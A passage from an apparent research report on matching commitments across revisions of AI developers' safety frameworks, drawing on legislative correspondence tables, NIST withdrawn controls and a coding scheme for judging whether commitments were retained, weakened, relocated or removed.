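Trained only on human labels, the language model averaged 76.8 across the five labels. Kim and colleagues raised this to 79.9 by first training it on 10,000 artificial pairs, which they made by swapping words, inserting synonyms, and cutting and adding phrases. A Smith-Waterman alignment score reached only 37.7 on the same task, though the comparison slightly favors the language model because a single number has to separate five categories. The model's advantage was smaller on section pairs that Wilkerson and colleagues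 had coded, where it was right in 52.4 percent of cases and the alignment score in 42.8 percent.

The model is weakest in the middle of the scale, where most revised commitments fall, and best at the two ends, where a simple comparison would often be enough. The labels also describe how much text two passages share, except for "almost identical", which requires nearly the same idea. An annotator who noticed that the pause sentence had stopped being a promise would have to label the pair "related", the same label used for any passage that had only gained a clause.

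In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared state bills with nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group. They trained a classifier to separate bills that shared specific language with a proposal from those that shared only its underlying concepts. The same distinction applies to a rewritten framework, where a new provision may keep the idea of an old commitment but none of its phrases.

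### What carries over to a safety framework

Two versions of a safety framework are short enough to compare in full. Pairing every commitment in Anthropic's version 2.2 with every one in version 3.0 makes 4,140 pairs, and an ordinary computer can align all of them quickly. The analyst therefore doesn't need a filter that might drop short passages before the comparison starts. The analyst also knows which version came first, whereas researchers who study Congress often don't know who borrowed from whom, since a bill that later became law may have influenced the others while it was pending.

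The studies' cut-offs are not suitable for AI safety frameworks because almost every commitment is too short to reach them. Each study's scoring determines the shortest unbroken copy that could pass.

| Study | Cut-off | Shortest unbroken copy that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Wilkerson and colleagues | 1,046, at 2 points per character | 523 characters |
| DSSG | 100, at 2 points per word | 50 words |
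| Linder and colleagues | 50, at 3 points per word | 17 words, and more after an adjustment for boilerplate |

The audit sentence has 53 characters including spaces, so an exact copy would score 106 under the first scheme, about a tenth of the required score. Kim and colleagues left out subsections of 30 words or fewer because their similarity is hard to judge. That rule would exclude all five invented provisions.

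Dividing each score by its highest possible value removes the penalty for being short. The testing provisions then reach 77 percent, the pause 78, the approval 57 and the audit 11. But short passages are also more likely to resemble each other by chance. Li (2016), in *Language Technologies for Understanding Law, Politics, and Public Policy*, found this when he traced the sections of four laws from the financial crisis. He scored each pair of sections by dividing the number of different words they shared by the number of different words in the two combined. "Short title" sections from unrelated bills were almost identical apart from the title, so he required a score of 0.88 for sections under 500 words and 0.75 for longer ones. By his measure the testing provisions score 0.69, the pause 0.64 and the approval 0.56. With his cut-off for short sections, none of the five would be matched to a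 counterpart in the new framework.

Parallel wording can also produce false matches. Suppose the developer had kept the biological testing sentence as it was and deleted the one on cyber risk. The deleted sentence would still score 19 of 22 against the biological one, because the two differ by a single word. That is more than the 17 it scores against the merged sentence, its true counterpart in the original example. Wilkerson and colleagues had the same problem in trade law, where hundreds of bills suspend import duties and may differ only in the characters that describe the thickness of a textile fibre. They left those bills out of their wider analysis. In a framework, such provisions are the core of the document, because developers often state the same rule for several kinds of risk.

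The methods used to remove boilerplate from legislation would also remove some commitments from safety frameworks. Wilkerson and colleagues treat clauses that require a report or protect whistleblowers as peripheral to a bill's purpose, but in a safety framework these are among the commitments an analyst wants to trace. Linder and colleagues lower the score of any alignment whose vocabulary resembles that of 1,000 others drawn at random, instead of making a yes-or-no decision about whether it is boilerplate. Within a single framework, this would mark down words like "safeguards" and "threshold", which are common because the commitments are about them.

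Changed vocabulary is harder for text-reuse methods to handle. The opening sentences of versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy align only on the policy's name, scoring 10 out of a possible 78 points. Embeddings might capture more of the resemblance in such passages, but they reflect ordinary word use. Furnas's embeddings, for example, came from news articles. A general embedding would not reflect the definitions that OpenAI's framework gives to "High" and "Critical".

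Researchers could set a cut-off for legislation because they had thousands of labelled examples. Linder and colleagues report that even the smaller set behind the scoring weights they borrowed contained 165 hand-labelled bills, or 13,530 pairs. One framework revision has perhaps 70 old commitments, and an analyst who had labelled enough of them to choose a reliable cut-off would already have done most of the matching by hand. Examples from other developers would enlarge the set but reflect different drafting habits.

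The scores remain useful for ranking. For each old commitment, a program can list the three or four highest-scoring passages from the new framework and its companion documents, and a person can read them side by side. In the invented example, the right passage ranks first for every provision that has a counterpart. The audit provision's best score within the framework is a 2, so the reader knows to look elsewhere. If none of the top candidates is a good match, the analyst still has to search the new text for the same idea in other words before recording the commitment as removed.

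Sometimes the people who moved the text have already recorded where it went. Congress regularly passes acts that gather hundreds of temporary duty suspensions, each of which began as a separate bill. Wilkerson and colleagues explain that the responsible committees usually publish a report matching these bills to the act's provisions.

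## How do lawmakers and standards bodies record where a provision went?

The committee reports on duty suspensions are one example of lawmakers recording where provisions went. When legislatures reorganise statutes without meaning to change what they require, the drafters publish a *correspondence table*, which lists each old provision with its counterpart or counterparts, if any. They compile it while moving the text, so they don't have to infer afterwards where anything went.

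### Disposition tables in the United States Code

The United States Code arranges the general and permanent federal laws by subject. Congress has enacted 27 of the Code's 54 titles as laws in their own right, according to *Positive Law Codification* (2026), a set of slides from the House's Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which drafts the codification bills. The other titles are editorial arrangements of statutes that Congress passed separately. To turn one of these titles into a law, Congress repeals the old statutes and restates them in a single new one, which is called *recodification*.

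Each bill comes with a *disposition table*, which lists the former sections on the left and what became of them on the right. The rows below are for Title 5, on government organisation and employees, which Congress recodified in 1966. They come from the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Tables I, II, IV, V and VI of the United States Code*. The third column translates them into the terms used for safety frameworks.

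| Former section of Title 5 | New section | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 12 | 2902 | Merged |
| 16a | 2903, 2904 | Split |
| 61b (1st, 2d sentences) | 5551 | Split by sentence |
| 61b (3d–5th sentences) | 6306 | Split by sentence |
| 48 | T. 28 § 514 | Moved to another title |
| 3 | Rep. | Repealed and not restated |
| 116 | Elim. | Not restated, but not repealed |

Splits and merges often overlap. New section 2903 combined part of old section 16a with old sections 18 and 92a, so a table that matched each old section to only one new section would misrepresent it. The compilers also worked with units as small as a single sentence or proviso when the drafting required it.

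An analyst of safety frameworks would also want the distinction between these two abbreviations. "Rep." means that Congress repealed the section at or before the recodification and did not restate it. "Elim." means that the drafters left the section out of the new title but Congress did not repeal it, so it remains law. The audit promise in the invented framework is similar to an "Elim." section, because the developer still makes it in a separate security document. "Rep." does not distinguish sections that Congress had repealed years earlier from sections that it dropped in the recodification itself. The 2026 slides use finer categories, with separate entries for provisions repealed as obsolete, repealed as unnecessary, and previously repealed.

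Drafters supplement the disposition table with a second table, in the order of the new title, which traces each new section to its former section and the public laws behind it. The disposition table does not explain changes of wording, so where a change needs explaining, drafters write a *revision note* beneath the second table. *Positive Law Codification*, a web page from the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, states that a restatement leaves the meaning and effect of the laws unchanged, but also lists clarifying ambiguous provisions and resolving inconsistent ones among the benefits. These aims conflict, because a drafter who settles an ambiguity rules out a reading that somebody might have relied on. Revision notes and the comment period after the bill's introduction give readers a chance to object.

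States have their own conventions, some of which can mislead anyone who counts repeals. Utah's Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel merged groups of old sections into single new ones in its *Recodification of Title 53B, Higher Education Code*. The drafters renumbered one section in each group, added the text of the others to it, and repealed the others, even though their text is still law. The drafters noted the merges in their table, so a careful reader can correct the count.

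### Origins and destinations in the United Kingdom

British drafters restate scattered statutes in a *consolidation Act* and publish two tables. The *table of origins* lists the sources of each new provision, and the *table of destinations* lists where each old provision went.

The table of origins for the *Charities Act 1993* (1993), which goes by the older name "Table of Derivations", has a row for section 97, shown here with the names of the Acts written out:

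| Section of 1993 Act | Derivation |
|---|---|
| 97 | Part of section 16(5), and section 46, of the Charities Act 1960; section 111(2) of the Companies Act 1989; section 1(1)–(4) of the Charities Act 1992 |

One section therefore draws on three Acts, and takes only part of one of the subsections it uses.

A destination table has the same form with the columns reversed. The example below comes from the *Destination Table* of the Air Navigation Order 2016, which is secondary legislation but uses the same kind of table as a consolidation Act. The left column lists provisions of the 2009 order that the 2016 order replaced.

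| Provision of the 2009 Order | Corresponding provision |
|---|---|
| 23 (except (2)) | 42 |
| 23(2) | 86 |
| 24 | omitted |

The drafters moved one paragraph of article 23 away from the rest and dropped article 24.

Readers need both a table of origins and a table of destinations, because reversing one doesn't fully reproduce the other. Reversing a table of origins does reveal splits. Section 56 of the Charities Act 1992 appears in the origins of sections 87, 88 and 89 of the 1993 Act and of its Schedule 6, so a reader can work out that the drafters divided it four ways. But it doesn't explain why an old provision is missing. Section 2 of the 1960 Act appears nowhere in the table of origins, and a reader can't tell from that whether the drafters left it out or Parliament had repealed it earlier. Only a table that starts from the old text has a row for every old provision. New material shows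 up as a blank in a table of origins and doesn't appear in a table of destinations.

When English sentencing law was recodified, Parliament's papers included a new table of origins as the bill progressed, so anyone checking the bill could use a table that matched the current text. The long title of the *Sentencing Act 2020* (2020) is "to consolidate certain enactments relating to sentencing", and according to the Sentencing Council's *Sentencing Code* page, it made no substantive changes to the law. The list of papers in the UK Parliament's *Sentencing Act 2020* (2020) has a table of origins for the bill as introduced in March 2020, another for the bill as amended by the Joint Committee on Consolidation Bills in July, and a third for the bill as it reached the House of Commons in September. The drafters also published notes and a table of destinations.

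Parliament had to make some changes to the law before the old sentencing provisions would fit together, and it did so in a separate statute, the Sentencing (Pre-consolidation Amendments) Act 2020. The Act's opening sections, starting with *Consolidation of sentencing legislation*, amend the old enactments to prepare for the consolidation. Critics could find the changes in this short Act, and the long Act that followed did not need to change the law.

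Parliament sometimes restates and reforms the law in the same Act. The *Companies Act 2006* restated almost all of the Companies Act 1985 while reforming parts of company law, and its tables identify which provisions Parliament re-enacted with changes and which without. Rewriting a safety framework is closer to this than to restatement alone, because the developer combines old text with new policy.

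### What courts presume about reworded law

A table shows where a provision went, but people may still dispute in court whether its new wording changed its effect. American courts presume that recodification does not change the law unless Congress clearly expressed an intent to do so.

*Fourco Glass Co. v. Transmirra Products Corp.* (1957) concerned whether a change of wording had changed where patent holders could sue. The old law let them sue an alleged infringer in the district where the defendant was "an inhabitant". When Congress recodified the law on federal courts in 1948, it changed this to where the defendant "resides". Another section of the revised code defined a corporation's residence to include any district where it did business. Applying that definition to patent cases would have let patent holders sue companies in many more places. The Supreme Court held that the definition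 did not apply. The revisers' notes treated "inhabitant" and "resident" as synonyms, and the Court found no clear sign that Congress had meant to alter where patent cases could be heard. The Court kept to this reading in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* sixty years later.

*Finley v. United States* (1989) applied the same presumption to a rewording that looked more significant. Barbara Finley's husband and two of her children died when their plane struck power lines near San Diego. She sued the federal government in federal court, as the law required, and wanted to add her claims against the city and the power company. The original statute had given federal courts jurisdiction over "any claim against the United States", and the 1948 revision had changed this to "civil actions on claims against the United States". Finley could argue that the new phrase covered her other claims, because a civil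 action can contain claims against several defendants. Five justices rejected this argument, finding no suggestion that such a minor rewording was meant to change the law. The following year, Congress passed a statute allowing such claims in most cases.

Under a related rule, a provision that is repealed and re-enacted at the same time stays in force without a break. In *Bear Lake & River Waterworks & Irrigation Co. v. Garland* (1896), a contractor who had worked on a canal in Utah claimed a lien, a legal claim on the property that secured his payment. The territory had repealed its 1888 lien statute and enacted a similar one in 1890. The Supreme Court held that the new statute continued the old one, with any modifications, because the shared provisions had never ceased to be in force.

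Under section 17(2) of the UK's Interpretation Act 1978, when an Act repeals a provision and re-enacts it, with or without modification, references to the old provision in other enactments count as references to the new one, unless the contrary intention appears. Regulations made under the old provision also stay in effect, as far as the new provision would have allowed them. Drafters therefore don't have to find and correct every cross-reference in the statute book. Safety frameworks have no such rule. If a developer promises in a model report to follow "section 4" of a framework and later renumbers the framework, readers have to infer which section the promise now refers to.

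British judges are also more willing to interpret a consolidation Act from its own wording. In *Farrell v Alexander* (1976), Lord Wilberforce held that a court should do this if it reasonably can, and go back to the earlier statutes only when there is a real difficulty.

The American presumption is hard to apply when a merge combines provisions that differed. *United States v. Wells* (1997) concerned the crime of making false statements to federally insured banks. The defendants argued that prosecutors had to prove their false statements were *material*, meaning capable of influencing the bank. The statute did not mention materiality. Congress had created the statute in 1948, when it recodified the criminal code and merged thirteen earlier offences, only three of which had expressly required materiality.

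Eight justices declined to read a materiality requirement into the merged text. They thought Congress had most likely dropped it deliberately, particularly since other false-statement offences in the same code kept theirs. The presumption of no change could not settle the matter, because a single sentence now covered all thirteen offences and either reading would change some of them. Requiring materiality would have narrowed ten, and not requiring it widened three.

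An analyst matching framework provisions faces the same problem whenever the merged provisions disagreed. Suppose the biological testing promise in the invented framework had called for outside experts, the cyber promise had not, and the merged sentence doesn't mention experts. The analyst can't describe the merge as just tidying, because at least one of the old promises has changed on any reading of the new sentence. The more natural reading is that the developer no longer promises to bring in experts.

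### How NIST marks withdrawn controls

Standards bodies revise their documents more often than legislatures recodify statutes, and their revisions usually do change what the documents ask for. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, publishes a catalogue of security and privacy safeguards called SP 800-53, which federal agencies have to use. Each safeguard, or *control*, has a number. When NIST withdraws a control, it leaves the number and title in the catalogue with a short note on where the content went. Revision 5, which NIST published in 2020, includes these:

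| Withdrawn control | Note |
|---|---|
| AC-13, Supervision and Review (Access Control) | Incorporated into AC-2 and AU-6 |
| SA-12, Supply Chain Protection | Incorporated into the SR family |
| SA-18, Tamper Resistance and Detection | Moved to SR-9 |
| SA-19, Component Authenticity | Moved to SR-11 |

"Moved to" means that the control has a new number, and "incorporated into" means that other controls have absorbed it. The SR family, on supply chain risk, was new in Revision 5, which is why the entries for several controls refer to it. NIST withdrew AC-13 in an earlier revision, but someone with a ten-year-old audit report can still look up the number and find where its content went. A developer could do the same with little effort by keeping the headings of old commitments in the new version, with a one-line note under each.

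The withdrawal notes don't record whether the new control requires as much as the old one did. They also couldn't reveal a change NIST made throughout Revision 5, when it removed the words "the organization" or "the information system" from the start of each control so that the controls would describe outcomes. A control could therefore keep its number and nearly all its text but no longer name who had to carry it out. An analyst of safety frameworks would have to examine an edit like that closely, because a change in who must carry out a commitment counts as material. NIST explained the change in the introduction to the revision. It also shares a comparison of Revisions 4 and 5 that the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, prepared for the Director of National Intelligence. The comparison summarises the changes to each control and assesses how significant they are.

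### Five relations for comparing provisions

NIST IR 8477, a 2024 guide to mapping security documents onto one another, offers a more precise vocabulary. One of its methods borrows from set theory and classes the relation between a concept in one document and a concept in another as one of five:

- *Equal*: the two have the same content, though perhaps in different words.
- *Subset*: the second contains everything in the first and more.
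- *Superset*: the first contains everything in the second and more.
- *Intersecting*: they overlap, but each contains something the other lacks.
- *Unrelated*: they have no content in common.

The analyst also records the basis for the comparison, which can be *syntactic* (how similar the wording is), *semantic* (how similar the meaning is) or *functional* (how similar the results of carrying out the two provisions are). The functional basis is the natural first choice for safety commitments because it compares what the developer has to do. The table uses this basis for the invented framework, with the old provision as the first concept.

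| Old provision | Compared with | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological testing | Combined testing sentence | Intersecting | The old one requires two more biological tests a year; the new one adds cyber tests |
| Cyber testing | Combined testing sentence | Intersecting | The old one requires two more cyber tests a year; the new one adds biological tests |
| Pause | Recommendation in the annex | Unrelated | The new sentence doesn't require the developer to do anything |
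| Audit | Sentence in the security document | Equal | Same words, same duty |
| Approval | Approval sentence | Equal or intersecting | Equal if the committee is the old board renamed; otherwise both require approval, but from different people |

The two "intersecting" rows don't show that testing became weaker, because each side of the comparison has something the other lacks. But if the analyst groups the two old testing provisions and compares them with the merged sentence, the relation becomes *superset*. Together, the old provisions required four biological and four cyber tests a year, which more than meets the new promise of two of each. The analyst should therefore compare all the old provisions in a merge with the new one, and the old provision in a split with all the new ones.

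How the pause provision is classified depends on the basis of comparison. An analyst who compares meanings but overlooks the difference between "will" and "should" would class the old sentence as a *subset* of the new one, because "developers" includes this developer and every other. The provision would then appear to have expanded, although the company no longer promises anything. The five relations describe only how much two statements overlap, so an analyst needs a separate column to record how firmly each one binds its author.

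A larger set does not always mean a stronger commitment. When Anthropic rewrote the footnote on insiders for version 2.2 of its policy, the new list of exclusions included all the old ones and added more, which weakened the commitment. Adding items strengthens a commitment if the provision lists the developer's duties, and weakens it if the provision lists exceptions to them.

### Why the legal presumption fits a framework poorly

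American courts presume that a recodification preserves the law partly because of how Congress passes one. The Law Revision Counsel describes its bill as a restatement and gives priority to relatively uncontroversial areas of law. The House typically passes the bill under a shortened procedure, and the Senate by unanimous consent. If a court later found a new policy in the rewording, it would be enforcing a change legislators had no reason to think they were voting for.

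A developer rewriting its framework usually announces that it has changed the substance, as Anthropic did with version 3.0 of its policy and OpenAI with version 2 of its framework. An analyst who still presumed that the old meaning carried over would credit developers with promises they had given up. If the analyst accepted only the developer's own account as a clear expression of intent to change a provision, the 27 material changes missing from Anthropic's account of version 3.0 would all count as rewordings that kept the old meaning.

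The reverse presumption, that every change of wording is a change of policy, would also cause errors, because developers sometimes edit for style, as Anthropic did in version 3.1. A general announcement that policy has changed doesn't show whether a particular sentence changed in meaning. The Supreme Court could check whether Congress had meant anything by replacing "inhabitant" with "resides" because the revisers had written notes on their choice of words. Developers rarely leave notes that detailed.

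Small updates are closer to recodification. When Anthropic called its main edits in version 3.1 clarifications, it gave much the same assurance as a recodification bill does, though Zhu found weakenings in that update. In Congress or Parliament, a committee and outside experts can test that assurance before the bill takes effect, and a court can settle later disputes about it. Anthropic's assurance had no comparable check, so an analyst should treat it as evidence of the company's intent and still compare the wording.

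Developers could follow the order of work behind the Sentencing Act. They would first publish policy changes as amendments to the existing text, where a redline shows them clearly, and then reorganise the amended text in a second version with a table of destinations. Readers could then fairly presume that the second version had not changed the policy. Anthropic did both in one step in version 3.0, so an analyst comparing it with version 2.2 can't rely on that presumption and needs a rule for deciding, passage by passage, which new text continues which old promise.

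## How do analysts decide that two passages are the same commitment?

To decide which new passage continues an old commitment, analysts can pair passages by their wording, as redline programs and text-reuse methods do, or by what they govern, as Zhu did in tracing the commitments of seven developers. They can also compare versions without pairing passages, by scoring each version against a fixed checklist. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks this way and compared the old and new versions of two.

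Wording is a good guide when the developer has kept its phrases, but a shared phrase can also lead to the wrong passage. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having external red teams, outsiders who try to defeat a system's protections, test its safeguards. In the August 2025 version, xAI "may also provide" external red teams with unredacted copies of its publications. A search for the phrase would pair the two passages, although the first is about testing and the second is about access to information. Zhu treated the August sentence as a separate commitment on disclosure and traced the testing promise to a different sentence, which is weaker about who does the testing.

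### Matching by the matter governed

Zhu's procedure starts by listing every commitment in the old version. A sentence counts as a commitment if its grammatical subject is the developer or a named role inside the company, and it has a verb of commitment, from "must" and "will" down to "may" and "consider". Statements of current practice also count, because in a policy "we test every model" commits the developer as much as "we will test every model". The list excludes sentences that define terms, describe risks, set out other parties' duties or report past tests.

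This rule gives odd results in some borderline cases. In the invented framework, the subject of "An outside auditor will review our security each year" is the auditor, so a strict reader would leave the audit promise out. Zhu traced at least one of Google DeepMind's capability thresholds as a commitment, although the thresholds are definitions and the rule doesn't cover them. Zhu's choice is sensible because a threshold's wording determines when the developer's other promises apply.

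Each commitment then gets one of nine categories. Six concern evidence about risk: what the developer evaluates, when it must evaluate and what result crosses a threshold, how it evaluates, which outsiders take part, what it discloses, and what it must do after a given result. The other three are governance, security and mitigation.

For each old commitment, the analyst looks in the new version for the passage that covers the same category and object. The object is what the commitment is about, such as testing for biological risk. The passages still match if the numbering, wording or place in the document has changed. The analyst records one of the first five outcomes below for each old commitment, then scans the new version for commitments with no predecessor and records those as added.

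| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Retained | The counterpart has no material change |
| Strengthened | Something material has moved toward a firmer duty, wider scope, a lower threshold, more outside involvement or more disclosure |
| Weakened | Something material has moved the other way |
| Relocated | The commitment survives only in a companion document or a section of recommendations |
| Removed | The commitment has no counterpart |
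| Added | The new commitment has no predecessor |

If a commitment has become stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu codes it as weakened and flags it as mixed. Of the 306 material changes to old commitments in the study, 54 have this flag.

### Six tests of materiality

A change is material if it affects at least one of six things. The real examples in the table come from Zhu's coding.

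| Test | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, risks or cases does the commitment cover? | Meta stopped covering models that only match the frontier |
| Threshold or trigger | What sets the commitment off? | xAI replaced a numerical limit on dishonest answers with a general standard of acceptable risk |
| Actor | Who acts or takes part? | An internal team takes over a review from an outside auditor (invented) |
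| Strength | How firmly does the developer bind itself? | DeepMind's safety cases, its arguments that a model's risk is acceptable, went from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Disclosure | What does the developer reveal, and to whom? | A developer publishes a summary instead of its full results (invented) |
| Consequence | What must follow from a result? | Meta's response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |

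Commitments have four levels of strength. The strongest includes "must", "will", "commit to" and statements of current practice. Next come "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Changing "will" to "aim to" is therefore material, but changing "will" to "must" is not.

Zhu treats a list introduced by "including" as defining the scope of the commitment, and one introduced by "such as" or "for example" as illustration. If a developer promises to test for "serious risks, including biological and cyber risks" and later deletes "and cyber", the change is material. If the original had said "such as" instead, the same deletion would not be material, because the developer would still be promising to test for serious risks.

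Zhu also rejected a simpler test based only on strength. Most of the material changes in the study altered what a commitment covers, who acts or what follows from a result, and that test would have missed them.

### The correspondence table for the invented framework

Applied to the five invented provisions, the procedure gives this table.

| Old commitment | Category and object | Counterpart | Outcome | Test that applies |
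|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological testing | Timing of tests, biological risk | Combined testing sentence | Weakened | Trigger: six months instead of three |
| Cyber testing | Timing of tests, cyber risk | Combined testing sentence | Weakened | Trigger: six months instead of three |
| Pause | Consequence, training | Recommendation in the annex | Relocated | Strength: "should" instead of "will" |
| Audit | Outside involvement, security | Same sentence in the security document | Relocated | None |
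| Approval | Governance, releases | Approval by the Deployment Committee | Retained, or a change of actor | Actor, if the committee is a new body |

There are no additions, because all three new sentences continue old ones.

The six outcomes do not cover every case, as the approval row shows. If the Deployment Committee is a different body from the Safety Board, the change is material, but the analyst cannot tell whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment without knowing who sits on the committee. It is best to record the available evidence and leave the outcome open.

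The rules as Zhu prints them don't cover merges or splits, so the table needs two more:

- For a merge, give each old commitment its own row and point the rows to the same new passage. Record no removal. Judge the new passage against all the old commitments together.
- For a split, keep the old commitment in one row and list every new passage that carries part of it. Record no additions for those passages. If some part of the old commitment is in none of them, its scope has narrowed.

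Without the last step of the merge rule, an analyst would flag both testing promises as mixed because the new sentence adds a second kind of risk to each, even though the developer was already testing for both kinds.

DeepMind merged two cyber thresholds in 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that version 2.0 of its framework had two with quantitative benchmarks, and that version 3.0 has a single definition. An analyst who allows each new passage only one predecessor would have to record one of the old thresholds as removed. If the analyst instead links each old threshold to the new definition in its own row, readers can ask the more useful question of whether a model that met either old threshold would also meet the new one.

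### Two errors and what they do to the count

An analyst can miss a true match or accept a false one. Suppose the old version has m commitments, the new one has n, and the analyst finds k one-to-one pairs. The analyst then reports m − k removals and n − k additions. Each missed match lowers k by one, so the report includes a removal and an addition that didn't happen, while each false match raises k by one and leaves out a removal and an addition that did.

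For instance, a framework might go from 40 commitments to 50, with 35 true pairs.

| Pairs found | Removals | Additions | Additions minus removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (five missed) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 35 (correct) | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 40 (five forced) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last column is always n − m, so neither error shows up in the totals. The revision looks drastic in the first row, and the developer seems to have removed nothing in the last. If the missed pair was an unchanged commitment, the error also produces a count of two material changes when there were none.

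An analyst who only partly matches a merge or split will record false removals or false additions, but not both. Analysts who trace a merged passage to only one of its predecessors will wrongly count the others as removed. If they find only one successor of a split commitment, they will wrongly count the others as new.

Which error is more likely depends on how broadly the analyst defines the object of a commitment. Suppose the developer in the invented example had kept the biological testing sentence and deleted the cyber one. If the object is "testing", the biological sentence seems to be a counterpart to the deleted promise, and the analyst misses the removal. If the object is "testing for cyber risk", the analyst correctly finds no counterpart. But in other cases, a definition this narrow can lead the analyst to treat a reorganised commitment as a new one.

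Analysts could disagree about how broadly to define Naver's testing commitment. In 2024, Naver aimed to evaluate its AI systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Its 2026 version has impact assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards. Zhu first recorded the old schedule as removed, but changed the outcome to weakened after two of three repeat codings found a counterpart in the new assessments. Naver's press release supports that change because it describes several other criteria as replacing the old performance-based one. Still, a reader who defines the commitment as a regular testing schedule could reasonably call it removed. Several rows for OpenAI and Anthropic raised the same question.

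No matching rule can prevent errors when the old text is incomplete. Naver's 2024 framework is publicly available in English only as a summary page, and Zhu warns that the comparison therefore overcounts additions.

Analysts can easily look for missed matches by sorting the unmatched old and new commitments by category and reading the two lists side by side. A missed one-to-one match leaves an entry in both lists. A missed part of a merge or split leaves an entry in only one, because its counterpart is already matched to something else. Forced matches don't appear in either list because both passages are already paired, so the analyst has to reread the weakest pairs and ask whether the new passage replaces the old one or would have been added anyway.

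### Renamed thresholds

Renamed provisions are hard to match because either the name or the commitment can change without the other. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a threshold called "Machine Learning R&D uplift level 1". A model reached it if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development so that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0 (2025), the threshold is called "ML R&D acceleration level 1", and a model reaches it if it "has been used" in this way and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

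The label doesn't help find the counterpart, because the thresholds still named "uplift level 1" in Version 3.0 are for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Comparing the definitions is more useful. The old one has 20 words and the new one has 16, with 15 in common, so they are 75 percent similar by the formula Git uses for renamed files. Both also state when a model's contribution to AI research becomes dangerous, which is further evidence that they match.

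Judging the effect of the change is harder than matching the two passages. With "can or" dropped, the definition, read literally, no longer covers a model that could speed up research but hasn't yet done so, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Replacing 2020–2024 with "historical rates" might make it easier to reach, if progress was slower over the longer period. Dropping "2x" leaves "substantially" without a number. Zhu coded the change as a weakening because the definition had lost its quantitative anchor. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rule that examples introduced by "e.g." are only illustrations, though the change of baseline would be material anyway. In its announcement, DeepMind described its threshold definitions as sharpened.

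Another DeepMind threshold changed its name and status but kept almost all of its text. Version 3.0 had an "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1" for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company couldn't rule out that they would seriously undermine human control. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls this threshold "Stealth and Situational Awareness" and changes only "work out" to "discover" in the definition.

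The old threshold was one of the Critical Capability Levels, and the new one is one of the Tracked Capability Levels, which cover less extreme risks. The duty has become firmer, although judging by the names alone it seems to have moved down a tier. Version 3.0 described its whole section on misalignment as illustrative and mentioned only monitoring that "may be applied". In version 3.1, DeepMind promises that it "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of any model that reaches the level.

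In a note dated April 17, 2026, attached to its announcement of version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) presented the tracked levels as an addition. An analyst who relied on that note would record one new threshold and one removed threshold, but in the framework itself a single threshold has a new name and stronger consequences. Version 3.0 also had an "Instrumental Reasoning Level 2", for models that could undermine control even while the company monitored their reasoning. Version 3.1 did remove that level, since none of its capability levels corresponds to it.

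### Renamed bodies

Version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework named three bodies that could review its decisions: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 requires approval from "the appropriate governance function" before DeepMind deploys a model that has reached a critical threshold. The old and new names share no words, but the role is the same, so analysts who match provisions by what they govern can pair them.

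The councils may still be doing this work, but the developer no longer promises in the framework that they will. This case is easier to code than the invented Deployment Committee, where the analyst had to find out whether a newly named body was the old one. Here the text alone shows that the developer has withdrawn the names altogether. Version 3.1 added a governance section that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't name any council.

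### Renamed documents

Developers sometimes rename the whole framework. Meta's "Frontier AI Framework" became the "Advanced AI Scaling Framework" in April 2026, and xAI's "Risk Management Framework" became its "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" in December 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists Meta's framework under its earlier name in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An analyst who treated Meta's renamed framework as unrelated to the old one would record all 49 earlier commitments as removed and everything in the new document as added.

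The change of title says little about how much else changed, as Zhu's counts show.

| Revision | New title? | Old commitments | Materially changed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | Yes | 49 | 24 | 57 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | Yes | 43 | 4 | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | No | 48 | 34 | 10 |

xAI changed little when it renamed its framework and rewrote much of it six months later under the same title. Titles can also coincide. "Frontier Governance Framework" is the name of Microsoft's main framework and also of OpenAI's companion document.

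Evidence that one document succeeds another therefore has to come from elsewhere. Meta's new version includes a log of changes from the old one. xAI published no account of its revisions, but it kept 39 of its 43 commitments without material change after the renaming, which is in itself strong evidence that the new document succeeds the old one.

### Scoring each version against a checklist

A checklist avoids most of these problems. Stelling and colleagues derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Each criterion has its own list of elements to look for. The criterion on risk tolerance, for example, covers whether the developer has stated the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

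A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. Firm promises score higher than discretionary ones. The method stays the same across versions, so a revision shows up as a change in scores.

A scorer using a checklist never has to decide which new sentence replaced which old one, so it doesn't matter whether provisions were renamed, reordered, split or merged. The scores also allow comparisons between developers. A checklist can reveal promises that nobody has made, such as a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, on which all twelve frameworks scored zero. Tracing can't reveal these gaps because it starts from what the old version contains.

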